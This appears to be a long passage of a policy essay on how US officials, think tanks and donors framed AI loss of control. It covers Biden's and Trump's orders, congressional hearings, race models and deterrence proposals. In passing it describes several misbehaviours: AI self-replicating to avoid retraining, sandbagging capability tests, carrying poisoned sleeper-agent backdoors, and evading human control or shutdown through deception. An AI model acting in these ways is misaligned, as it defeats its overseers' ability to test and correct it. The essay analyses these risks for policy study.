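| Loss of control | Companies to report any tests they have run for self-replication | Voluntary tests of "system autonomy" by the AI Safety Institute |

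Part of this difference is reasonable. Testers need classified knowledge to judge whether a chatbot's advice on building a warhead is sound, but not to see whether a model can copy itself to another server. Biden's other instructions to the institute are harder to defend. He told it to publish guidance for developers on measuring biological, chemical and cyber capabilities, on societal risks such as harassment, and on preventing malicious use. He did not mention autonomy, although developers had the least experience with it.

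Two passages in the memorandum could have given officials authority to work on misalignment, though neither required it. One defines "AI safety" to cover "unintended behavior of AI models" as well as malicious use. In the other, Biden told eight agencies to prioritize research on safety and trustworthiness, and said this research "may include" interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

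### Twenty-five texts and thirty codes

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells looked for threat logic and risk logic in 25 texts from government bodies, technical organizations and experts, and two news outlets, CNN and *The New York Times*. They used text-analysis software to tag passages with 30 codes, most drawn from securitization theory and the rest added after a first reading. They applied the code "security" 1,367 times, "risk" 1,135, "control" 659, "militarization" 575, "regulation" 457, "threat" 383 and "adversary" 255. "Security" appeared together with "risk" 145 times, with "threat" 90 times and with "adversary" 25 times.

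The government texts mostly followed either risk logic or threat logic. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classed Biden's 2023 order as mainly risk logic because "risk" made up 42.24% of its codings and "regulation" 20.32%, compared with 1.60% for "militarization". They classed the National Security Commission's 2019 interim report as threat logic. "Militarization" made up 10.67% of its codings and "regulation" only 3.34%, and the report referred to China 696 times. The share for "militarization" was even higher, at 43.7%, in a 2020 report from the Congressional Research Service. Two of the 25 texts, including a 2024 State Department statement, followed neither logic and read like normal politics.

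Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think the split is mainly institutional. A national security commission looks for adversaries, while a White House instructing civilian departments writes about regulation. They also considered whether the split depended on the president, since most of the threat texts came from Donald Trump's first term and risk texts were more common under Biden. They could not settle this with so few documents, and one of Trump's 2020 orders leaned towards risk.

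Most of the technical texts presented humanity as what needed protection. The May 2023 statement still followed a threat logic, because it spoke of extinction and called for urgent action. Scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety also warned of catastrophe, but they asked for research and prudent international governance, which is closer to risk logic. Exceptions to the focus on humanity included *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay in which the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner cast the United States as defender of the "free world" against China.

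These counts are useful for comparing the tone of documents, but much less useful for studying loss of control. The word "control" can also refer to export controls or arms control, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells did not separate these meanings. It occurred with "catastrophic" 41 times and with "adversary" only 13 times, but this may not mean that people who discuss control are thinking about disasters rather than enemies. The main contrast among government texts also depends heavily on two documents.

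A larger problem is that word counts do not measure what officials have to do. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that reporting rules like those in the 2023 order are standard in aviation and medicine and could easily be part of normal politics, but Biden imposed them under a defence law. For other rules, which covered foreign customers of American cloud companies, he relied on a national emergency over cyberattacks. An order can use the language of risk management and still depend on exceptional powers. A deadline for work on the evasion of human control would not have changed the percentages much either, though it would have made a considerable practical difference.

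### What a model can do and what it tends to do

People worried about misalignment had good reasons to accept loss of control being grouped with weapons and cyberattacks. Senators already understood nuclear licensing and biological weapons, and were much easier to persuade about deceptive software when it was presented as another risk of the same kind. Some tests for the other risks also provide evidence about loss of control. A model that is bad at hacking, for example, will have trouble breaking out of its developer's computers, whatever goals it acquired in training.

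Security measures can overlap in the same way. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give an example: a government that makes AI companies guard their model weights against Chinese spies also keeps the weights from terrorists and may slow the spread of dangerous models. They compare this to the United States abandoning biological weapons for its own security, which made everyone safer. They count loss of control among the dangers that threaten every state individually, so even a purely selfish government would have reason to prevent it.

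The critics object that tests designed for misuse measure what a model can do and reveal little about what it tends to do. Toby Shevlane and colleagues had already drawn this distinction in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, published in May 2023, and argued that developers need tests of both. If testers tell a model to copy itself to another server and it succeeds, they learn that it has the ability, but not whether it would do so without being asked, for example after reading an email about a plan to retrain it. To find that out, they would have to set up such a situation and watch, preferably without the model detecting that it was a test.

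To judge whether a model could contribute to a biological attack, a government mostly needs to know whether the model is able to help build a weapon, because it can safely assume that somebody will want that help. That assumption doesn't help if the model starts behaving dangerously without being asked. Capability tests also depend on the model trying its best. A misaligned model might deliberately do badly, and the testers would then underestimate its ability and conclude that it was safe.

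The critics are right that the grouping pushed government testing towards what models can do. In the memorandum, Biden asked for tests of "capabilities" or "capacity" for each of the named dangers, including autonomy. But the fault was in how officials used the list, and it doesn't justify keeping loss of control off it. They could also have asked the institute to test what models tend to do, without taking anything away from the other agencies.

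### The House hearing of June 2026

Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025 and signed his own on 2 June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of the new order's tasks resemble those in Biden's. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency, which specializes in electronic spying and cyber defence, decides which systems count as "covered frontier models", and developers can voluntarily give the government access to them. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes this as part of a struggle within the administration to find a clear policy on oversight.

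Two days later the House subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure protection held a hearing on AI security. Hendrix (2026) published a transcript in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*. The chairman, Andy Ogles, said that the order's classified benchmarks would measure cyber capabilities. Much of the discussion was about Anthropic's Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company had first shared it with a limited group of organizations to let them repair their systems. Jack Cable, who runs a software security company, said that only 6% of the 1,500 flaws Anthropic had disclosed with Mythos's help had been fixed. Ogles also warned about biological weapons and about Chinese companies that copy American models and remove the safeguards.

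Members several times mentioned AI systems that act on their own, but nobody asked whether such a system might pursue the wrong goal and resist correction. Ogles called AI agents "an entirely new attack surface", meaning a new way for hackers to get in. Delia Ramirez, the senior Democrat, asked about an ordinary malfunction. She wanted to know who would be legally responsible if an autonomous system guarding a city's water supply mistook a clean computer for a compromised one and shut it down. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, said he did not know. Near the end, in response to a point about government surveillance, Ogles said the last thing anyone wanted was to create "Skynet", the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, "or an observation tool that suddenly gets away from us".

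A subcommittee on cybersecurity will naturally talk about cyberattacks, so we can infer little about its members' beliefs from the fact that they didn't discuss misalignment. One piece of testimony was still relevant to misalignment. Chris Meserole, who directs an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, said that many cyber benchmarks were close to saturation, meaning the best models now get nearly full marks. A test of ability can show that a model is too weak to escape its developer's control. Once all the leading models are able to escape, testers can no longer use such a test to distinguish safe models from dangerous ones, and have to look at what the models tend to do instead. Meserole himself drew a different conclusion, that the government and industry should invest in better measurement.

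Seth Magaziner, a Democrat from Rhode Island, worried that the system was still voluntary. He asked what would have happened if Anthropic had sold Mythos to Vladimir Putin, or released it to anyone who wanted to extort money or disable a power grid. He also asked which part of government should vet new models, naming the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the country's civilian cybersecurity agency as possibilities. He said he was glad that Mythos had scared at least some people in the administration enough to take "AI safety" seriously. The dangers he had described under that name all involved people misusing the model.

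## How think tanks and funders carried the concern to officials

Biden's 2023 executive order listed evading human control as one mark of a dangerous model, in words almost identical to a line in a research paper from that July. Think tanks, fellowship programmes and their donors brought this concern to Washington, and they had begun to reframe it before most officials saw it.

### From a donor to a proposal

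The process usually starts with money, and the best-documented donor is Open Philanthropy, which gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses data to decide how to do the most good and takes the risk of an AI catastrophe very seriously. Politico listed many of its grants in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published in October 2023. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) got $55 million before its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. RAND, which has done research for the American military since the 1940s, got $5.5 million in April 2023 to study risks from advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity.

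Some of the people this money pays for move in and out of government. Jason Matheny, who had co-chaired the task force behind the 2016 research plan, was CSET's founding director. He held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022 and then became head of RAND, where he could spend both of the 2023 grants as he saw fit. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that he brought Benjamin Buchanan from CSET into the White House under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a 1970 law that lets universities and nonprofits lend staff to the government. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed it.

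The same law lets a nonprofit pay a fellow's salary itself. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first fellows of what became the Horizon Institute for Public Service. By October 2023, Horizon had fellows working on AI or biosecurity for Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the senators leading the majority leader's work on AI legislation. Another fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI, worked for Blumenthal.

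These experts then have to restate a research worry in terms that a committee can use, such as who owns the computers, because a committee cannot legislate a neural network's goals. In *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, Matheny (2023) told the Senate committee on homeland security in March 2023 about cyber weapons, disinformation and engineered pathogens. He suggested that the government consider tracking where high-performance computing hardware goes and what people use it for. He came closest to misalignment when he asked for safeguards, in systems the government buys, against AI "misbehaving due to accidents or adversaries". The hardware proposal was clever because it would be useful both to people worried about misaligned AI and to people worried about China, without requiring them to agree on the reason for it.

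### A phrase and a number

The July 2023 paper came from 24 researchers at AI companies, universities and think tanks. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, proposed safety standards, reporting rules and possibly licences for the most capable models. They thanked two senior figures at Open Philanthropy, among many others, for feedback. Their wording and one of their numbers can be followed through the next three years:

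- **April 2023:** Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had worked in the White House with Matheny, emails a licensing proposal to several people at a network of policy groups. He writes that he has shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, and asks the recipients to keep it off the public internet.
- **July 2023:** Anderljung and colleagues list "evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation" among dangerous capabilities. They give 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations as an example of a threshold for regulation.
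- **19 September 2023:** Alstott proposes the same threshold to a Senate subcommittee.
- **30 October 2023:** Biden's order refers to "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation" and uses the same threshold for its reporting rule.
- **2 June 2026:** Trump, who has rescinded Biden's order, signs his own, which the Congressional Research Service describes as stopping short of formal licensing.

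The phrase and the number seem to have spread separately. Alstott (2023), in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, used the number but not the phrase. He spoke mostly about biological weapons, and came closest to discussing loss of control when he included "progressively more general intelligence" in a list of threats. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

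The phrase changed less than the policy around it. Anderljung and colleagues gave four examples of dangerous capabilities, and the order's drafters dropped the one about persuasive disinformation. In a footnote, the researchers had worried about systems with both "the ability and the propensity" to deceive their users. They also wanted developers to assess how controllable a model is, as well as what it can do. The drafters kept the ability to deceive but did not ask developers to assess propensity or controllability. But the researchers had themselves listed evasion of control under "capabilities", so officials did not start the habit of testing what models can do rather than what they tend to do.

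In a letter to RAND that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, Senator Ted Cruz complained that Biden's order "captures all six" of Alstott's recommendations. The order covers roughly the same subjects, but its requirements are weaker. Alstott wanted the government to require secure procedures at AI developers, while Biden only made the companies report what procedures they had. Alstott also wanted independent assessors, with the possibility of holding back an unsafe model, but Biden asked companies for their own test results. Alstott's identity checks would have covered anyone running a very large computation, while Biden's covered only foreign customers.

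### How different institutions describe the danger

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has no single view of AI's risks. Its spokesperson told Politico that some of its researchers emphasize AI's present harms as well as long-term risks. Its director, Dewey Murdick, testified beside Alstott. He began his testimony, which CSET published, by observing that officials constantly receive warnings about "looming threats or game-changing technologies," all demanding urgent action.

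RAND's best-known statement of the danger is a February 2025 paper by Jim Mitre and Joel Predd. Mitre presented its argument to a Senate armed services subcommittee that March in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre 2025). He warned that AGI might produce a sudden "wonder weapon", shift the balance of power between states, help amateurs build weapons, become an independent actor, or drive rivals into a dangerous race. Misalignment comes under the fourth heading, "artificial entities". Mitre defined it correctly and explained that an AGI's objectives might give it a reason to resist being turned off. However, calling the system an actor "on the global stage" also makes it sound like a small hostile country, a kind of threat defence officials already have ways of dealing with.

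Mitre advised planning, and using the five problems to judge the next defence strategy. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes one form this took, a series of exercises in which a simulated National Security Advisor leads participants through an AGI crisis. At a speaker series in June 2025, summarized in NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Mitre warned that progress on one problem could make another worse. Such subtle points are easily lost in retelling. The Washington Times (2025), for example, opened its report on the Senate hearing with the wonder weapons.

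The Federation of American Scientists, which veterans of the Manhattan Project founded in 1945, gave more attention to loss of control. On 18 September 2025 it held a forum in the Capitol with the Future of Life Institute, which paid for it. About 80 people came, including two Democratic congressmen, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu. According to the Federation's *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), several speakers warned that systems built to achieve goals in competitive or profit-driven settings might deceive people or avoid shutdown if this helped them. Participants doubted that a Manhattan Project for AI would work. The Federation's options included war games on loss of control, independent testing, interpretability research, and a coordination hub modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center. It did not propose a pause in development, although the Future of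 Life Institute had publicly called for one in 2023.

In Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), the final report of the same project, the authors adopt a formula familiar to security officials:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

In this formula, a threat is an actor with intentions and capabilities. The formula works well for terrorists, but misalignment may involve no hostile actor. An analyst could then set the threat to zero, which would make the risk zero however poorly anyone understood the system. The paper avoids this by allowing AI systems themselves to count as threats. It also acknowledges that the line between threat and vulnerability may blur, since weak oversight (a vulnerability) could let a system escape control and become a threat. This is a sensible fix, but it means the terms are no longer independent, and an official who scores each one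 separately will probably underestimate the danger.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, has warned that China could deliberately cause a similar technical problem. Mahmood (2026) presented the institute's testimony, *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, to the House committee on China on 16 April 2026. He described "model poisoning", in which an attacker plants text where AI companies will collect it as training data. The model learns to behave normally until it encounters a hidden trigger. Researchers had managed this with as few as 250 documents, and larger models did not need more. Mahmood argued that China could therefore turn an American model into a "sleeper agent", and that attempts to train the behaviour out might only teach the model to hide it.

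That last finding comes from a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, who trained such models on purpose. They worried that an attacker might plant hidden behaviour in a model, or that a model might acquire it without an attacker, by learning to look safe during training while it kept other goals. Mahmood took up only the first worry. This is a nearly pure case of absorption, although he did not misreport the science and the threat he described is real. Some of his remedies would help with both worries, such as protection for whistleblowers and $50–100 million a year for CAISI, the government's small testing office. Others, such as guarding against Chinese spies among a laboratory's staff, would do nothing about a model that acquired hidden behaviour on its own.

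The R Street Institute, which favours free markets, argues that fear of AI is itself a danger because "fear-based policies" would let China win. Its *Testimony in Review* describes Adam Thierer's appearance at an April 2025 House hearing on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. His "nightmare scenario" was the United States ceding AI to countries like China, and he wanted Congress to override or suspend state AI laws.

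| | What needs protection? | What is the danger? | What remedy follows? | Who decides? | What has dropped out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND: Mitre | US national security | Five problems, including an AGI that resists shutdown | Planning | Defence and security officials | Technical work on alignment |
| Federation of American Scientists | US and global security | Misuse, escalation and loss of control | Testing, war games, a coordination hub | Federal agencies, with companies and allies | Any limit on development |
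| America First Policy Institute: Mahmood | America's lead in AI | Chinese theft and sabotage | Security standards, mock attacks, a stronger CAISI | Congress, the Pentagon and the National Security Agency | Bad goals that no enemy planted |
| R Street Institute | American innovation | Chinese dominance, helped by regulation | Fewer rules, open-source AI | Mostly the market | Misalignment altogether |

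Two of these institutions kept loss of control as a concern, and both had funding from donors who worry about it. This doesn't show that the money changed anyone's conclusions, but the suspicion that it did led to the main political fight over these groups.

### The charge that donors captured policy

Politico reported in an October 2023 investigation that Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that attention to extinction would draw lawmakers away from bias, misinformation and privacy. She also thought licences would entrench the biggest AI companies. The donors had ties to two of those companies. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and a senior Open Philanthropy officer sat on Anthropic's board. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the fellowships a conflict of interest. Soon afterwards,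 Fortune (2023) wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington", and Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, found that most of the city's new AI policy groups had links to effective altruism.

Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, replied that the OpenAI grant was for safety work and bought no shares. He also said that rules for the most capable models would burden rich companies, not small ones. Remco Zwetsloot, who runs Horizon, said it did not select fellows for their beliefs about long-term risk or send them to particular offices. RAND said its guidelines prevent funders from influencing its conclusions. Moskovitz promised to give any profit from Anthropic to charity, and in 2025 he moved his stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his foundation.

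Levine had a point about the reporting rule. Alstott described its threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations as several times more than any existing system had used, so small companies were far below it. But a licence could stop a newcomer from catching up, which was Raji's concern. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had opposed licensing that June because it "looks like picking winners", which makes it harder to argue that the company's friends were promoting licences on its behalf. Horizon's position is weaker, because an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in catastrophic risks, though it also said it expected no particular worldview.

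### Access and influence

A fellow's job in a Senate office shows access, but proving influence requires evidence that the fellow changed a decision. Politico documented extensive access for the Horizon fellows but did not identify any provision that one of them had caused. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether the senator's fellow was working on his licensing plan. In any case, licensing was the most ambitious idea that RAND's experts promoted, and neither Biden's order nor Trump's includes it.

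The evidence about RAND and Biden's order is much stronger. According to Cruz's letter, Matheny acknowledged RAND's help days before Biden signed, and Politico later reported that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, especially for the section on safety and security. RAND's spokesperson described this as initial recommendations for some provisions. An AI researcher quoted by Liberty Nation, a conservative website, said acting as "the initial recommender" made RAND an "influence operation" and no longer a source of technical assistance. The label is harsh, since governments regularly ask RAND for recommendations, but it is hard to deny that RAND influenced the order.

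RAND's influence is distinct from that of its donors, though. Matheny was working on AI safety policy in 2016, seven years before the grants that Cruz complained about. The Washington Examiner itself pointed out that donors often support people who already agree with them. Buchanan told the newspaper that in the White House he answered only to Biden and senior staff. The money probably had less effect on what these experts believed than on how many of them there were and whether they had a draft ready when the White House wanted one. That still gave the donors considerable power, and few of the researchers who worry about present harms had a comparable sponsor.

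The same test applies to industry. The Daily Herald describes a supper club of technology executives and investors, led by Jacob Helberg, that favoured a nationalist policy against China and later received money from Peter Thiel's venture firm. The club helped draft and promote the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban. This evidence of influence is at least as strong as the evidence against RAND, and it concerns an act of Congress rather than an order that the next president could cancel. By contrast, *PCAST is Another Lever of Corporate Influence* (2026), by the Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate power, mainly documents access. It reports that the first appointees to Trump's council of science advisers included billionaires and technology executives but only one scientist.

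Zwetsloot's best argument for the fellowships was that government offices should have their own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists could not overpower them. He said he hoped programmes like his would one day be unnecessary.

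## How competition with China changed the argument

Experts who worried about advanced AI at the start of the 2020s mostly asked how to stop anyone at all from misusing it. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how, from about 2022, the focus shifted to China in particular, as an authoritarian state that might misuse AI or reach AGI first. The fear of losing control went the same way. It began as a reason for caution and became a reason for speed, through an argument in four steps:

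1. Advanced AI may escape human control.
2. China would be less careful with it than the United States.
3. The United States must therefore get there first.
4. So the United States must not slow down.

This is the fullest version of race framing, the claim that the main AI danger is a rival country developing advanced AI first. Officials who accept this claim can take the alignment problem seriously, agree with safety researchers about how dangerous the technology is, and still oppose nearly every rule the researchers propose.

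But the argument works only if such a system is difficult but possible to control, so that a careful developer with enough time would succeed where a hasty one would fail. If nobody can control it, it makes no difference which country builds it. If control is easy, China will manage it too, and the remaining worry is Chinese power.

### A lead to spend on safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best case for this view in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In one chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that superintelligence will give whoever has it a decisive military advantage. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition with a 20-to-30-year technological lead beat the world's fourth-largest army in 100 hours of ground fighting and lost 292 people. He reasons that if AI compresses decades of military research into a few years, a lead of a year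 or two could be just as decisive.

Aschenbrenner expects "extreme safety risks" during the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems do AI research and rapidly improve their successors. Developers might need to pause for six months during it, or divert much of their computing power to alignment research. He argues that the United States needs a lead of something like two years, rather than two months, so that it can "cash in" part of it for safety. He considers an early treaty fanciful, because either side could gain a huge edge by secretly breaking it. He proposes that the United States wait until its victory is certain, then offer China a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting safety rules.

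A lead can be measured as the number of months the rival would need, at its current pace, to reach the leader's present position. If the leader stops advancing for six months to work on safety and the rival continues at that pace, the lead shrinks by six months.

| Case | Lead at the start | Rival's progress in six months | Position at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival keeps its pace | 12 months | 6 months of work | Leader 6 months ahead |
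| The lead is short | 2 months | 6 months of work | Rival 4 months ahead |
| Rival steals the weights on the first day | 12 months, cut to zero | 6 months of work | Rival 6 months ahead |
| Rival doubles its pace in response | 12 months | 12 months of work | Level |

The argument about theft assumes that the rival has enough computing power to use what it steals. Aschenbrenner thought security at American laboratories was so poor that China could easily take their secrets, and better security was his most urgent demand. But a developer that guards its weights perfectly can still lose ground through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Mahmood's 2026 testimony for the America First Policy Institute cites warnings about this from Google and Anthropic.

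There is good evidence that rivals speed up in response to each other. In 2017 Google's AlphaGo program defeated China's top Go player, and two months later Beijing published its national AI plan. Chinese commentators called the defeat a "Sputnik moment", according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). The commission, which advises Congress, also reports that American limits on chip exports helped speed up the development of China's own chip industry.

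The American lead was also shorter than Aschenbrenner hoped. Industry insiders quoted in the commission's report put Chinese companies at least a year behind in early 2024, and the chairman of Alibaba said two years. In June 2025, Jack Clark (2025) said in *Testimony of Jack Clark* that, judging by some of Anthropic's security tests, the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 models were only about six months behind the American frontier when they were released. These estimates use different measures, but a six-month pause would use up a lead that short.

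A bigger difficulty is that a government might not be willing to use up its lead on safety work. Aschenbrenner writes that a lead of "mere months" might be militarily decisive. A president who believes that will see every month of delay as a threat to the nation, so a convincing military argument makes the essay's safety advice less likely to be followed. Agreeing in advance on test results that would trigger a pause might help, but the chapter contains no such rule. Gideon Futerman goes further in *Against Aschenbrenner*, arguing that this way of talking makes the dangerous world it describes more likely.

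### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had studied the problem mathematically a decade earlier, in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, each team has some capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Cutting safety makes a team faster, and the team with the best combination of capability and haste builds the AI first. Its AI is safe with probability *s*. Otherwise there is a disaster, which every team values at 0. A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a rival's at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. At *e* = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 each considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

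Take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by an amount *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − *d*. Doing so is worth about *s* − *d* to it, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. It holds back as long as the second figure is at least as large as the first, which means as long as *s* is no greater than *d*/*e*. The leader therefore picks the highest level of safety that doesn't tempt its rival to gamble:

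*s* = *d* / *e*, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the winner's AI is safe 30% of the time. Doubling the lead to 0.6 raises this to 60%, which supports Aschenbrenner. But halving the enmity to 0.5 with the lead still at 0.3 also raises it to 60%. If a country's campaign to double its lead also doubles the enmity, the winner's AI is no safer than before.

The model's most surprising result is that information can make disaster more likely. Suppose two teams are bitter enemies, and each has a random capability between 0 and 1. If neither knows its own capability or the other's, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and disaster follows half the time. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on its lead, which averages one-third, and the chance of disaster rises to two-thirds. Teams that learn they are nearly level have the most to gain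 from taking risks, and the added danger outweighs the extra caution of teams that learn they are far ahead.

The model is very simple. Each team sets its safety level once, and nobody can negotiate, inspect or sabotage. It also assumes that any information teams have about the size of the lead is correct. Under the model's formula, a leader who wrongly believed its rival was close behind would take the same risks as in a close race, so overestimating China could itself be dangerous.

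### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made its top recommendation a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It asked Congress for long-term contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and for a Pentagon "DX" rating, which gives a project priority for supplies. The recommendation included no funding for alignment research, no testing and no conditions for pausing the project. Elsewhere in the chapter, the commissioners discussed AI safety largely to assess whether China was sincere in discussing it. They adopted Aschenbrenner's idea of a race but omitted his reason for wanting a lead.

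Three months later, a reporter asked the commissioners how they had factored in the concern that humans could lose control of AGI. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, answered by saying who he wanted to own it: "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week" (Axios, *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI*, 2025). He added that there were definitely risks along the way and that people would have to confront them.

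In the same interview he said that the United States should assume China's progress could surprise it at any time, and should not wait for intelligence agencies to confirm that progress. This is a reasonable way to treat an uncertain danger. The commission did not propose treating loss of control the same way, which would mean preparing before anyone had proof that the systems were dangerous.

The commission had little evidence that China was racing towards AGI. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner whose supper club had promoted the TikTok law, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published in Obsolete, the journalist Garrison Lovely found only a handful of mentions of AGI in the commission's 793-page report, all in the sections recommending that the United States build it. China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 set a target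 of an industry worth about $190 billion at 2024 prices, which looks like ordinary industrial ambition. Lovely compared the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. The Soviet Union actually had four intercontinental missiles, while the United States had dozens.

There is better evidence that China wants to win a broader competition in AI. Chhabra (2025), a former White House technology official, told a Senate hearing that Xi Jinping had urged party leaders that April to "firmly seize the initiative in AI". Xi also admitted that China lacked some of the core technologies. But a country can pursue leadership in AI without trying to build AGI. *Two Loops* (2026), by staff of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes a Chinese advantage that comes from using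 AI throughout manufacturing and collecting the resulting data. It warns that limits on China's training hardware might not prevent this advantage, even if they succeed. This kind of competition has no endpoint, so the idea of getting there first hardly applies.

Some of the commission's critics shared its goal. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, called American leadership in AGI vital but preferred the Apollo programme as a model because it drew on the whole of society. The pseudonymous writer Gwern raised a harder objection in a comment that Lovely reprinted. Gwern asked what the United States would do with a one-year lead if its success showed China that AGI was possible and led China to start its own crash programme. The United States could sabotage Chinese laboratories, threaten war, license the technology to China, or enjoy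 the economic growth until China caught up. Aschenbrenner's answer was to offer a deal, but the commission's recommendation covers only acquiring the capability, not what to do with the lead.

### Deterrence instead of victory

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang rejected the Manhattan Project idea in *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025. Hendrycks had organized the 2023 statement on extinction, Schmidt had chaired the National Security Commission on AI, and Wang ran Scale AI, a company that supplied training data. They argued that a crash programme would frighten rivals, because the United States could dominate them if the programme succeeded and an uncontrolled AI could destroy them if it failed. A sensible rival would therefore act before the outcome was clear. It would spy on the project, sabotage it with cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres.

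Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang described a stand-off in which no country bids for dominance, because each expects the others to wreck the attempt. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They wanted governments to make the stand-off more stable, for instance by spelling out how they would escalate and by building data centres away from cities. They also wanted to keep AI chips and model weights from terrorists, and to strengthen the American economy and armed forces, partly by making more chips in the United States.

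Their strategy deals with loss of control better than the commission's does, because it treats a runaway American system as a danger too. It also doesn't depend on China being careless. In the race model, the threat of sabotage removes the reward for cutting corners.

It is unclear whether the threat would work. Spies can count missile silos, but a breakthrough in AI may be a better algorithm running on the same computers, so they could miss it or report one that doesn't exist. The strategy would also fail if even one hidden project succeeded despite the sabotage. An attack on a data centre might start the war that the strategy is supposed to prevent. And a pause enforced by sabotage would help with alignment only if somebody used the time to work on it.

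Aschenbrenner had seen the same danger. He expected "tremendous" incentives for first strikes, and he wanted to offer China a deal partly to prevent a desperate attempt at sabotage. But his plan is most dangerous just before the offer, when China realizes it is about to lose. The papers in RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) consider whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the race itself.

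### Would China be less careful?

The best evidence that it would comes from Clark, Anthropic's head of policy. Anthropic asked DeepSeek's updated R1 model 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons, and it refused only four. Two of Anthropic's models refused 12 and 13. Clark wrote that DeepSeek, unlike every leading American laboratory, had published no policy for testing its models for dangerous capabilities or behaviour. Anthropic did find signs of intervention in the model, but mainly to keep it in line with Communist Party doctrine.

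These tests show that one Chinese company had weak safeguards against misuse, but they reveal little about how China would handle a system that resisted correction. Evidence in the commission's report suggests that China would want tight control over AI, although the commissioners didn't draw this conclusion. According to the report, China requires companies to put their chatbots through a government security review, prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 test questions, and submit thousands of questions that the model will refuse to answer, about half of them political. The commissioners presented these rules as a handicap for Chinese AI. They also thought that Chinese officials might hesitate to defer to AI in military decisions, because the party tightly controls its strategic weapons.

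Censorship does not make an AI aligned, since a chatbot that avoids discussing Xi Jinping might still deceive its developers. But a government so preoccupied with control has strong reasons of its own to fear losing control of an AI. Lovely quotes the China specialist Matt Sheehan, who called a party document from July 2024 the clearest sign yet that worries about AI safety had reached the top leadership. China could still be more reckless if it were behind and desperate to catch up, but the race would be partly responsible for that recklessness, which makes it a weak argument for intensifying the race.

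### The hearing of 25 June 2025

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party heard from three witnesses that day: Clark, Mark Beall and Thomas Mahnken, who heads a defence think tank (*Algorithms and Authoritarians*, hearing transcript, 2025). The chairman, John Moolenaar, opened by declaring that the United States was in a new Cold War.

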